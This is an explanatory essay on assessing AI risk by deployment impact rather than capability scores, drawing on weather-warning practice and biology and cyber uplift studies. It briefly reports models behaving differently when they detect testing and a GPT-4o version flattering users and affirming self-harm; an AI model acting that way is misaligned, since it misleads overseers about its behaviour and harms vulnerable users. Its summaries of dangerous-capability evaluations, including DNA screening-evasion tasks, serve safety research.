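# Evaluating AI risk by deployment impact rather than by capability alone

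## Why a capability score is not an estimate of harm

An impact-based assessment of an AI model estimates the harm that would follow from making the model available in a particular way at a particular time. It begins with tests of what the model can do. Companies and governments already rely partly on such tests when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 national governments. The assessor then considers who will be able to use the model and how well the people and systems those users can reach could withstand an attack or an accident. Weather services made a similar change when they went from warning about wind speeds to warning about what the wind would do.

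Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software and, on a test of 100 known flaws, writes a working attack for 60. Its developer could offer it through a hosted service to 400 people in vetted security teams, where the developer can read the logs and close an account. Or the developer could post the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which 200,000 people then download.

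The test score is 60 out of 100 for both releases, but their expected losses can be very different. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each year one in 10,000 vetted users and one in 1,000 downloaders try an attack that would have been out of reach without the model. A tenth of the attempts succeed in either case, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The vetted release then leads to 0.04 attempts a year and an expected loss of $2,000. The download leads to 200 attempts and an expected loss of $10 million, 5,000 times as much.

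The score still matters, since fewer attacks would succeed with a much weaker model. But further testing would not have revealed the factor of 5,000, which comes entirely from the number of users and their intentions. Timing also affects the harm. If the vetted teams had the model for three months before anyone else and repaired enough flaws to halve the attackers' success rate, making the same model available for download afterwards would cost $5 million a year.

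### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Disaster researchers have separate words for what changed between the two releases and what stayed the same.

| Term | Meaning | On the road | With the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm; for AI, what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm | A car moving at speed | The ability to write working attacks on software |
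| Exposure | Who and what the hazard can reach at a given place and time | The people on that car's route this evening | The organisations that attackers with the model can reach this year |
| Vulnerability | How easily the exposed people or systems come to harm once the hazard reaches them | A passenger without a seatbelt | A clinic that has not installed last year's security updates |
| Risk | The probability and size of harm that result from hazard, exposure and vulnerability together | The chance of a crash this evening, and how bad the injuries would be | The chance of break-ins this year, and what they would cost |

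Releasing a model's weights affects risk mainly by increasing exposure. The model's ability stays the same, but more people can use it, which puts more potential victims within their reach. Hostile intent fits this scheme less neatly, because natural hazards such as earthquakes have no intent. It is simplest to count hostile users as part of exposure, since they determine whom the ability reaches.

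The three-part view comes from research on floods, storms and earthquakes. The UN's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (UNISDR) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of death, injury or damage over a given period. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN guide, traces vulnerability to physical, social, economic and environmental conditions, so two towns in the path of the same storm can face quite different risks.

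Some AI researchers have adopted this scheme. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Its example is a driver, who can reduce hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the UN climate panel's version, which adds a fourth factor, "response", for measures that counter a risk. Its example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards include opaque workings and poor training data, and a defendant's ethnicity, economic position and education can add to vulnerability.

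Writers who borrow the term "vulnerability" from disaster research disagree about whose vulnerability they mean. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a survey of assessment frameworks, applies the word to the AI system, which may be easy to trick or break. Hendrycks and Mazeika also lean toward this meaning when they say that research on making AI systems more robust reduces vulnerability. The disaster researchers' meaning is more useful for judging a release, because the harm falls on the clinic.

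In safety engineering, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this definition from an international product-safety guide. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI writers often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Khlaaf's more serious objection was that general-purpose models come with no written description of the conditions they should handle. Engineers assess a self-driving car against such a description, which might specify certain roads and weather. Without one, Khlaaf argued, a general-purpose model's risk is intractable to evaluate because the model has too many possible applications.

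That is a good reason to distrust any single risk rating for a model. It is a weaker objection to an estimate for one way of releasing the model over one stated period. For such an estimate, an assessor can at least list the users and the likely targets, although many uses will still be missing from the list.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, lists the usual subjects: cyberattacks, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It presents the tests as a way to assess "certain hazards", which is roughly accurate. One such test found that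 leading language models had overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in virology. That result shows what the models can do, but not who would use the help or whether those people could get access to a laboratory.

The tests vary widely in how close they come to the event people fear. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the ideal experiment for biological and chemical weapons. Capable people with no relevant training would get basic equipment, some money and the model, and would try to make and release a weapon, while a control group tried the same without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but a laboratory could substitute a harmless organism and set only the hardest steps. Alternatively, a human expert could stand in for a future model over chat, which would show where in the process advice helps most.

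Most of the tests that Karnofsky found in use in 2024 were far simpler. Many measured whether a model could answer questions about chemistry or biology, which is strictly easier than guiding a novice through the whole job. A model that fails such a test probably cannot do the harder task, provided the testers drew out its full ability, but passing does not show that it can.

Developers test their own models, and government bodies and outside testers also run evaluations. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute when Karnofsky wrote) and its American counterpart. The outside testers include METR, which Painter, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes as a Berkeley nonprofit working mostly on tests of AI agents, autonomy and the automation of AI research. Outside testers are not always independent of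 developers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope. The results also don't combine into one picture of a model. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, notes that existing tests are tied to one company, cover one capability or report figures that nobody can combine.

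A score can also be an inaccurate measure of the hazard itself. Karnofsky points out that a model may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools than it had in testing, and that it may do well only because it has memorised similar tasks. Some models now behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. For such reasons, the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower limit on what a model might do. Moderate scores do not always indicate a low hazard either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that several middling abilities can support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

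Better testing would fix some of this, but not the gap between what a model does and how it affects its users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations look at isolated prompts and answers, while safety in real use depends on who is using the system and for what. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily one version of GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people. The model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The flattery was only a nuisance for most people, and the serious harm fell on users who were already vulnerable.

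### The if-then rule

Companies usually act on test results through if-then commitments. In Karnofsky's wording, if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. The capability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold, though companies word their thresholds differently. Karnofsky's example is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to guard the weights against theft. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can act when a model comes near the threshold.

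The rule has advantages. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can both accept it, since it requires little until the capability appears. It also gives test designers something definite to look for. And it has affected what developers do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

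Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside conditions, such as who is likely to attack. They contrast this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit is a risk threshold, a level of expected harm that triggers a response, and AI developers' frameworks typically contain no such number.

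The hypothetical model shows when a capability score works as a stand-in for harm and when it doesn't. Suppose the company's threshold is 50 out of 100. The model scores 60, so the company must keep attackers from getting the model's help. It can do that by offering the model as a service to vetted users. In this case the threshold correctly prevents the company from releasing the model as a download, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

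Now suppose a second model scores 45, which triggers no safeguards, and the company posts its weights. If the attackers' success rate falls in proportion to the score, from 10% to 7.5%, the expected loss is $7.5 million a year, compared with $2,000 for the stronger model when it is available only to vetted users. A lower threshold would cover the second model, but it would also require expensive safeguards for some releases that would have done little harm.

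Something similar is happening in practice. The Singapore scientists wrote in July 2026 that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack skills, would probably spread within months, in some cases through downloadable models with ineffective safeguards. If another developer's model matched Mythos on a test, we would learn little more about the hazard, but exposure to it could increase greatly.

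### What the assessment has to settle

The estimate is useful only if it can change a decision. There are five to make:

- whether to release the model at all;
- to whom;
- with which safeguards;
- when;
- when to look again.

"Release" here ranges from use inside the developer's own company, through small trial groups and hosted services with varying checks on who gets access, to downloadable weights. Developers often use the most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how companies approve this use.

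The decisions also depend on one another. A content filter may make it acceptable to give more people access, and a month's delay may give defenders time to install updates. Established risk standards therefore call for a new assessment once the safeguards are in place. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer adds more safeguards or stops, and may have to withdraw a model already on the market.

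Scheduled reassessments are not enough. New tools can make a model more capable without any change to its weights, and a hosted model may gain a million users in a few months. Either development can make last month's estimate of harm worthless.

An assessor who borrows the weather services' approach starts with the hazard, asking what the model adds to what its users could already do. The assessor then estimates exposure and vulnerability separately for each way of releasing the model, and combines all three into an expected harm. The developer can use that estimate to choose the users, the safeguards and the release date, but must also decide whether some capabilities call for action regardless of the estimate. Warnings then have to reach people who can act on them, and after the release the assessor checks the forecast against what happened.

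## How weather services moved from hazard thresholds to impact warnings

For most of their history, national weather services forecast the weather and left other people to work out its effects. *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services* (Fleming, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) explains how the services could warn about those effects as well. The guidelines were written for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, and base their case on two tropical cyclones that hit Asia about a month apart in late 2013. The forecasts of both storms were accurate, but the warnings still failed many of the people who received them.

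### Two storms that forecasters got right

Typhoon Haiyan reached the Philippines in November 2013 with sustained winds of up to 275 km an hour. PAGASA, the national weather agency, had given accurate and timely warnings of heavy rain and wind, and the government had sent planes and helicopters to the regions where it expected the worst. By mid-January officials had counted 6,201 dead and 1,785 still missing. Many of the deaths came from the storm surge, the seawater that the wind drove ashore. Fleming and colleagues think evacuations would probably have been larger and earlier if people had better understood the risks, above all the surge. They made this judgement in hindsight and did not estimate how many lives an earlier evacuation would have saved.

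The Saffir–Simpson scale, the usual measure of a storm's strength, would not have helped much. It sorts storms by sustained wind speed, and a family cannot work out from wind speed how deep the water will be in their street. Haiyan was in category 5, the highest, which begins at 157 miles an hour, compared with 130 for category 4.

Fitow was a much weaker storm. In Shanghai, 156 mm of rain fell in the 18 hours from the evening of 7 October, the most in any such period since 1961. The city's weather service raised its alert to orange at 05:36 the next morning and to red, the highest level, at 07:38. By then the morning commute was well under way, on the first day of work and school after a national holiday. Water covered 97 roads, and people stuck in traffic could neither reach work nor get home. The alerts went to more than 18 million people, and the public wanted to know why they had come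 so late.

The forecasters had followed their procedures. Each alert level had a rainfall threshold, and the rain passed the threshold for a red alert only during the rush hour. The time of day and the end of the holiday did not affect the alert level, so the same rain at three o'clock on a Sunday morning would have produced the same red alert, though it would have stranded far fewer people. If the forecasters had been free to consider the commute, they could have warned people before they left home. That would have given commuters some lead time (the time between a warning and the harm, in which people can protect themselves), but it would also have meant more false alarms, because forecasters who warn earlier know less about how much rain will fall.

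Shanghai's weather alert levels shared a weakness with the capability thresholds in AI companies' if-then commitments. Neither accounted for how many people were exposed to the danger.

### From millimetres of rain to a slower journey

Fleming and colleagues divide the change into stages and show how a service might word its message about the same kind of heavy rain at each stage.

| Stage | Heavy-rain example | What it includes |
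|---|---|---|
| General forecast | A cold, wet and windy day, with very heavy rain at times in the afternoon and evening | Hazard |
| Warning with a fixed threshold | 30–40 mm of rain between 14:00 and midnight | Hazard |
| Warning with a threshold agreed with users | Up to 3 mm in ten minutes, which would make the drains overflow | Hazard, vulnerability |
| Warning with a threshold that varies by place or time | By place: 20–30 mm on low ground, 50–60 mm above 1,500 m. By time: 15–20 mm during the rush hour | Hazard, vulnerability |
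| Impact-based warning | 20–30 mm, with flooding that may close roads across the south-east | Hazard, vulnerability |
| Impact warning | Journeys on the A111 likely to take an hour longer tomorrow afternoon | Hazard, vulnerability, exposure |

Anyone with a rain gauge can check whether rainfall has passed a fixed threshold. Forecasters can also attach a probability, such as a 60% chance that the wind will pass a given speed. But a fixed threshold is based only on the weather. To agree a threshold with users, forecasters have to learn about the place where the rain will fall. A city's engineers know how fast rain must fall before the drains overflow, and the warning can use that rate. Such a warning would normally go only to the city authorities. Forecasters make similar arrangements with airports.

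Forecasters issue an impact-based warning because they expect a consequence, such as closed roads, and the warning names that consequence. An impact warning also names who or what will suffer it. The guidelines illustrate the difference with the bora, a strong wind on the Croatian coast. In an impact-based warning, the forecaster writes that the wind may delay or cancel ferries. An impact warning requires the forecaster to know the ferry routes, so that they can write that ferries to the island of Brač will most likely not sail tonight. Fleming and colleagues expect that in many countries civil protection agencies and other partners will handle impact warnings.

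The labels in the last column are not always applied consistently. In their definitions, Fleming and colleagues treat a storm at rush hour as a case of higher exposure, since more people are out in it, but in their heavy-rain example they count rush hour as vulnerability. Exposure is the better label, because different measures reduce exposure and vulnerability. Staggered working hours would lower exposure to a flooded road, while better drains would make the road less vulnerable. The last two stages are also not clearly separated in everyday use. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, calls its warnings impact-based, although its forecasters consider where people are and what they are doing.

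### The risk expression

The guidelines also put the relationship into symbols:

Risk of impact (x, t) ≡ hazard (x, t) ∪ vulnerability (x, t) ∪ exposure (x, t)

Here x is a place, t is a time, and ≡ means "is defined as". The sign ∪ normally stands for the union of two sets, which contains everything that belongs to either of them. Fleming and colleagues use it to join the level of forecast uncertainty, the degree of vulnerability and the level of exposure. It does not mean multiplication, and the expression gives no way to calculate a number.

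The sign is best read as "taken together", because a strict set-theory reading doesn't work either. A union contains something whenever one of its parts does, so a typhoon over an empty ocean would count as a risk. Yet Fleming and colleagues state that there would be no disaster risk without people or property in a dangerous place. They also point out that someone can be exposed without being vulnerable, as with a household on a floodplain that has the money to adapt its building.

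Multiplication would correctly give zero risk for the empty ocean, where nothing is exposed. But it only makes sense for quantities that can be meaningfully multiplied, such as the user numbers, success rates and costs used to calculate the hypothetical AI model's expected loss. If an assessor scores vulnerability as 2 and exposure as 3 on five-point scales, the product of 6 has no clear meaning.

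The most useful part of the expression may be the (x, t) after each term, because all the factors can differ between two towns on the same day, or in one town between morning and night.

### Thresholds that move

Croatia's weather service sets separate heat thresholds for eight towns. These are the daytime maximum temperatures, in degrees Celsius, for five of them:

| Town | Moderate | High | Extreme | Level at 36 °C |
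|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knin | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.0 | Moderate |
| Osijek | 35.2 | 36.7 | 38.8 | Moderate |
| Zagreb | 33.7 | 35.1 | 37.1 | High |
| Gospić | 32.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 | Extreme |
| Dubrovnik | 32.3 | 33.2 | 34.7 | Extreme |

An afternoon at 36 °C is thus an extreme hazard in Gospić but only a moderate one in Knin, so any single national threshold would be wrong for one of them. If the service used Knin's extreme threshold everywhere, Gospić would get no extreme warning until the temperature was 3.6 degrees above its own limit, while using Gospić's would lead to extreme warnings in Knin on days that do not reach even the moderate level there. The service's thresholds for night temperatures vary even more. A night that stays above 20 °C is extreme in Gospić, while in Split the moderate level starts at 25.8 °C.

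Setting such thresholds requires knowing how heat has affected people in each place. Météo-France, the French weather service, worked with the national public health institute, which had records of deaths. They compared mortality surveys with past temperatures, built an index from combinations of extreme temperatures, and adapted the thresholds across the country, with considerable differences between the north-west and the Mediterranean south-east.

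Thresholds can also change from one day to the next. The Flash Flood Guidance System, which the Hydrologic Research Center in San Diego developed, estimates how much rain over a given period would make the streams in a particular basin flood, taking into account the rain that has already fallen. In a hypothetical example, a dry basin floods after 60 mm of rain in three hours, so a forecast of 40 mm does not trigger a warning. After two wet days, the ground can absorb little more water and the estimate falls to 25 mm, so the same forecast does trigger one. The US National Weather Service has used the system for many years.

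Even a moving threshold on the weather is sometimes not enough, because the worst effects don't always occur where the weather is worst. For St Jude's storm, which crossed Britain on 28 October 2013, the Met Office used a model to estimate the risk that wind would overturn vehicles, and mapped that risk along the road network in four bands from low to high. The highest risks were not where forecasters expected the strongest winds. Fleming and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, but it could arise because the risk also depends on the traffic and on how exposed the road is. A tall, empty lorry on an open bridge may overturn in a gust that would hardly move a car behind a row of trees.

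A model of this kind calculates each step explicitly, which requires detailed data on exposure and vulnerability. Guangdong province in southern China had one by August 2013, less than two months before Fitow. Its weather service fed a forecast of a typhoon's landfall, rain and wind into the model to estimate the likely damage, and mapped the impact in seven grades. Transport and disaster departments used the map to plan their work. A service without such data can instead ask people with experience, such as road managers, what a storm of a given size usually does. Fleming and colleagues accept that judging impact directly from the strength of the weather, as services have traditionally done, can still help to identify and reduce risk, but this method does not explicitly account for exposure and vulnerability.

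### How a British forecaster picks a colour

Britain set up its national warning service in 1988, after the Great Storm of October 1987. The service later began basing its warnings on impacts instead of weather thresholds. This change followed a 2004 law on civil emergencies and consultation with emergency responders and the public, according to the Met Office's guide for app developers, *National Severe Weather Warning Service* (2026). The Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised?* dates the change to 2011.

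A British forecaster chooses a warning's colour by judging how bad the effects could be and how likely effects of that severity are. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* describes four levels of severity. When rain is expected to have a minor impact, water collects on low-lying land and a few roads, and the Met Office issues no warning. At the moderate level, some homes and businesses flood. At the significant level, deep or fast-flowing water endangers lives and cuts off some communities for a time. At the extreme level, flooding is widespread, buildings may collapse and communities may be out of reach for days.

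The forecaster also considers the time of day, week and year, the location, how wet the ground is and any local events. One tree falling across a railway can do more harm than several falling in remote countryside. A little rain may cause a flood after a long wet spell, and a modest gust may damage buildings that an earlier storm has weakened. When dense fog persists, it causes most of its disruption on the first day or so, before travellers and transport companies adjust, so the Met Office has no extreme level for fog.

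The likelihood in question is that of the effects, not of the weather. Rain may be almost certain while flooded homes remain improbable. With both judgements made, the forecaster finds the matching square on a grid. The clearest published example is in the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, which emergency planners in England and Wales receive every day. As of April 2026 its grid looked like this:

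| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

If forecasters see a very small chance of severe flooding five days ahead, they issue a yellow warning. If the chance grows, they raise the warning to amber and finally to red, even though the possible flood is no more severe than before. The yellow warning gives emergency services early notice of a flood that will probably not happen. With a fixed rainfall threshold, the weather service could only either issue a warning or issue none.

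The drawback is that one colour can cover quite different situations. Yellow may mean that minor flooding is probable, which is fairly common. It may also mean that severe flooding is possible but not expected, which the Flood Forecasting Centre rarely forecasts. In the first case, a council might clear drains and put out signs. In the second, it might check that rescue boats and shelters are ready, though it usually would not need them. The centre therefore advises planners to consider likelihood and impact separately before they look at the colour.

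*The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, 2023) relates the grid to expected value, in which a person weights each outcome by its probability. An 80% chance of £1 million in damage and an 8% chance of £10 million both have an expected cost of £800,000, so it is reasonable to give them the same colour. The match is only approximate, because the grid gives somewhat more weight to severity than to probability. On the flood grid, a very low likelihood of severe impacts is yellow, but a high likelihood of minimal impacts is green. A low likelihood of severe impacts is amber, while a high likelihood of minor ones is yellow. The Met Office also puts severity first when it ranks warnings of the same colour for display, using likelihood only to break ties.

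Forecasters publish the grid position with each warning, but many people never see it. Taylor, who studied how the public responds to these warnings, notes that news media and the Met Office's app typically show only the colour. In the Met Office's *Yellow warning of thunderstorm affecting South West England*, forecasters expected 20–30 mm of rain in three hours fairly widely, with a small chance of more than 50 mm in a few places. They placed the warning at a low likelihood of medium impacts. People who saw only the colour could not have known whether to expect a little flooding almost everywhere or serious flooding in a few towns.

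Rating an AI model with a single colour would create the same problem, although the Met Office does not make this comparison. "Amber" could mean frequent small frauds or a remote chance of a disaster, and the developer would need different safeguards for each.

Forecasters have to judge which scenario to put on the grid and how likely it is. The Flood Forecasting Centre uses a reasonable worst case, so actual floods are often milder than its forecasts. *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that estimates likelihood using ensembles, which are many runs of a forecast from slightly different starting points. If 30 of 100 runs end in a flood, forecasters can start from a rough probability of 30%. The aim is to make the estimates more objective and more consistent from one storm to the next.

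British agencies also differed until recently in how they used and described their grids. Lattimore and colleagues explain that Storm Bert and other storms had shown that users needed the same message from every agency. In October 2026 the Met Office and the flood agencies adopted a common grid, which the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* presents as a way to improve decisions. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, the likelihood levels now come with percentages, and the impact levels are minor, moderate, significant and extreme. The labels also changed because phone software sorts international alerts by words such as "minor" and "extreme" and ignores the colour, and the old British labels had put some warnings in the wrong category.

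### What WMO added in 2021, and how far countries have got

WMO published a second part of its guidelines in December 2021. The first part explains the idea and the stages, while the second mainly covers how to put them into practice, with case studies and new research on exposure and vulnerability. It grew out of a 2019 meeting where more than 20 national weather services exchanged experience with researchers and aid organisations. WMO (2022) told its members in a letter that the original guidelines remained relevant.

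The new part gives more attention to hazards that set off other hazards. A cyclone can bring a flood and a storm surge, which damage power lines and then leave hospitals without electricity. The new part also covers anticipatory action, in which aid organisations act on a forecast before the disaster. WMO's *Impact-based forecasting informs anticipatory action* (2021) describes farmers in the Philippines strengthening shelters before a typhoon lands, and aid workers in the Peruvian Andes handing out veterinary kits for alpacas before a cold wave. The aid workers could not have known which supplies to bring from a forecast of temperature or wind alone.

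Partnerships receive the most emphasis. Celeste Saulo, then director of Argentina's weather service, described the country's new warning system for heat and cold, which meteorologists had designed with experts from the health ministry. The ministry took part because the warnings had to focus on health effects, especially among vulnerable groups.

Progress has been slow. In 2021 WMO judged that countries were still in the very early stages of putting impact-based warnings into practice. WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) found that 119 countries (60%) reported having an early warning system for several hazards, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Among small island states, the share was only 43%. The count also includes systems that warn about the weather and not its effects, so it does not measure how many countries have made the change that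 Fleming and colleagues recommended.

Rich countries have also been moving toward impact warnings. Canada now colour-codes its weather alerts by expected damage. Earlier alerts concentrated on figures such as rainfall and wind speed, according to Can Geo Education's school lesson plan *Canada's New Colour-Coded Weather Alerts*. In Scotland, the first version of a national flood model left out impact. A research centre, the Scottish environment agency and the Met Office then built a second tool to estimate how much impact a flood could have and how likely it was, according to UKRI's *Flood forecasting to protect what matters most*.

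### Repeated events, records and partners

Forecasters can estimate the effects of weather because similar weather recurs. Hot spells return most summers, so the French services could compare deaths with temperatures. The method is weaker for rare extremes. In 2013 Shanghai had its heaviest 18-hour rainfall since 1961, and the city had changed too much for the effects of the earlier rain to be a good guide. The effects of a new AI capability can be even harder to estimate, because there may be no earlier case. But past break-ins and frauds show what happens once an attacker succeeds, so an assessor has some evidence about the later steps of an attack even when the first is new.

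Impact warnings also depend on records of what each event did. Rain gauges don't record flooded cellars or late ambulances. Fleming and colleagues suggest that services collect such information from webcams, phones, transport systems and social media, but warn that it will be of little use until agencies agree on common formats. Insurance work can help, as in one programme for Pacific island countries that has gathered data on buildings household by household. In slides for a parliamentary group on flooding, the Met Office (2025) reported that it works with flood agencies on its reviews after rain and floods, and that its performance target covers the impact level, area and timing of warnings. A comparable record for AI would be hard to build because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

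Meteorologists do not normally learn about drains, hospitals or evacuation plans, so they rely on people who do. In Britain, the main public bodies concerned with natural hazards formed the Natural Hazards Partnership in 2011 to coordinate their research and advice. Partners in such arrangements have to agree who issues which warning, who may use whose data and how they will judge the results. Similarly, AI developers can test what a model does, but a hospital's staff are more likely to know which of its computers have not been updated for two years.

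## Measuring what a model adds to what people can already do

For misuse risks, the first thing to measure is a model's uplift, or how much it adds to what its users could do without it. A model that only repeats what anyone can find in a textbook may score well on a test and still add nothing. Evidence about uplift comes from written questions, simulated tasks, and trials in which some people work with the model and others work without it. Researchers have used all three methods in biology.

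### Question-and-answer benchmarks

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025, even in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). Many models now do as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models whose weights can be downloaded on a similar test about human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

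Specialists need time to write and check the questions for an automated test, but a developer can then rerun it on each new model with little effort. Reflection AI ran each of its automated biology benchmarks three times on all 13 models. However, a developer learns little from a test once every model beats the experts. Anthropic left some tests out of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanied the model) because an earlier model had already reached the top of their range.

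Laboratory work is also messier than written questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's benchmark instead uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, but it still doesn't test how people use the model. A virologist knows what to ask and may notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may do neither.

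### Simulated tasks

Most harmful projects have many steps, and a model that handles each step fairly well may still fail to complete the project. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time and cannot retry. Its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. A gain of four percentage points on each step can therefore mean nearly four times as many finished attacks.

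Evaluators test whole sequences by giving an agent tools and a goal. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for the agent to break into. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested leading agents on a range that imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this range the best public stand-in for the ability that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but does not treat a score on it as the success rate of real attacks. Every run starts from the same point of entry to keep the results comparable, whereas a real attacker must first find a way in. A real company may also have staff who notice the intruder.

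*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three biology tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, though the agents were weaker where the task called for new reasoning. The researchers also ran some of the robot programs in a laboratory, and the robot assembled the intended DNA. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but it covers only three experiments.

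These tests cost more than question sets because someone has to build a secure environment and recruit experts for comparison. They also tend to be small. Reflection AI used ten DNA sequences for each of two tasks from *ABC-Bench*, and nobody ordered the DNA to see whether a supplier would refuse. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. On the screening task, the company's Beam model averaged 28%, but 52% when only the best of three attempts counted. A user who can recognise a good answer will therefore get better results than the model's average.

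### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Someone who wants to use a model's advice to cause harm still has to understand it and carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in the largest public trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

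For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together simulate the production of a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them during the final weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

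The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times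 as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it should count for less than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

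### A trial on digital tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners with models from the same period, but only on computer-based work. Ten participants without scientific or technical training alternated between AI and ordinary web searches. Another 47, who could program, typically each did one longer task with either AI or web searches. The AI users could choose from several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

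AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

On one long virology task, however, the AI group did no better than the others (53% against 58%). The researchers suspect this was because every participant had received the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to add. The study also had weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Much of the evidence on written questions comes from the same ten people, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

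*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review that draws on both trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The comparison is loose because the trials also differed in their participants and tasks. One likely reason for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

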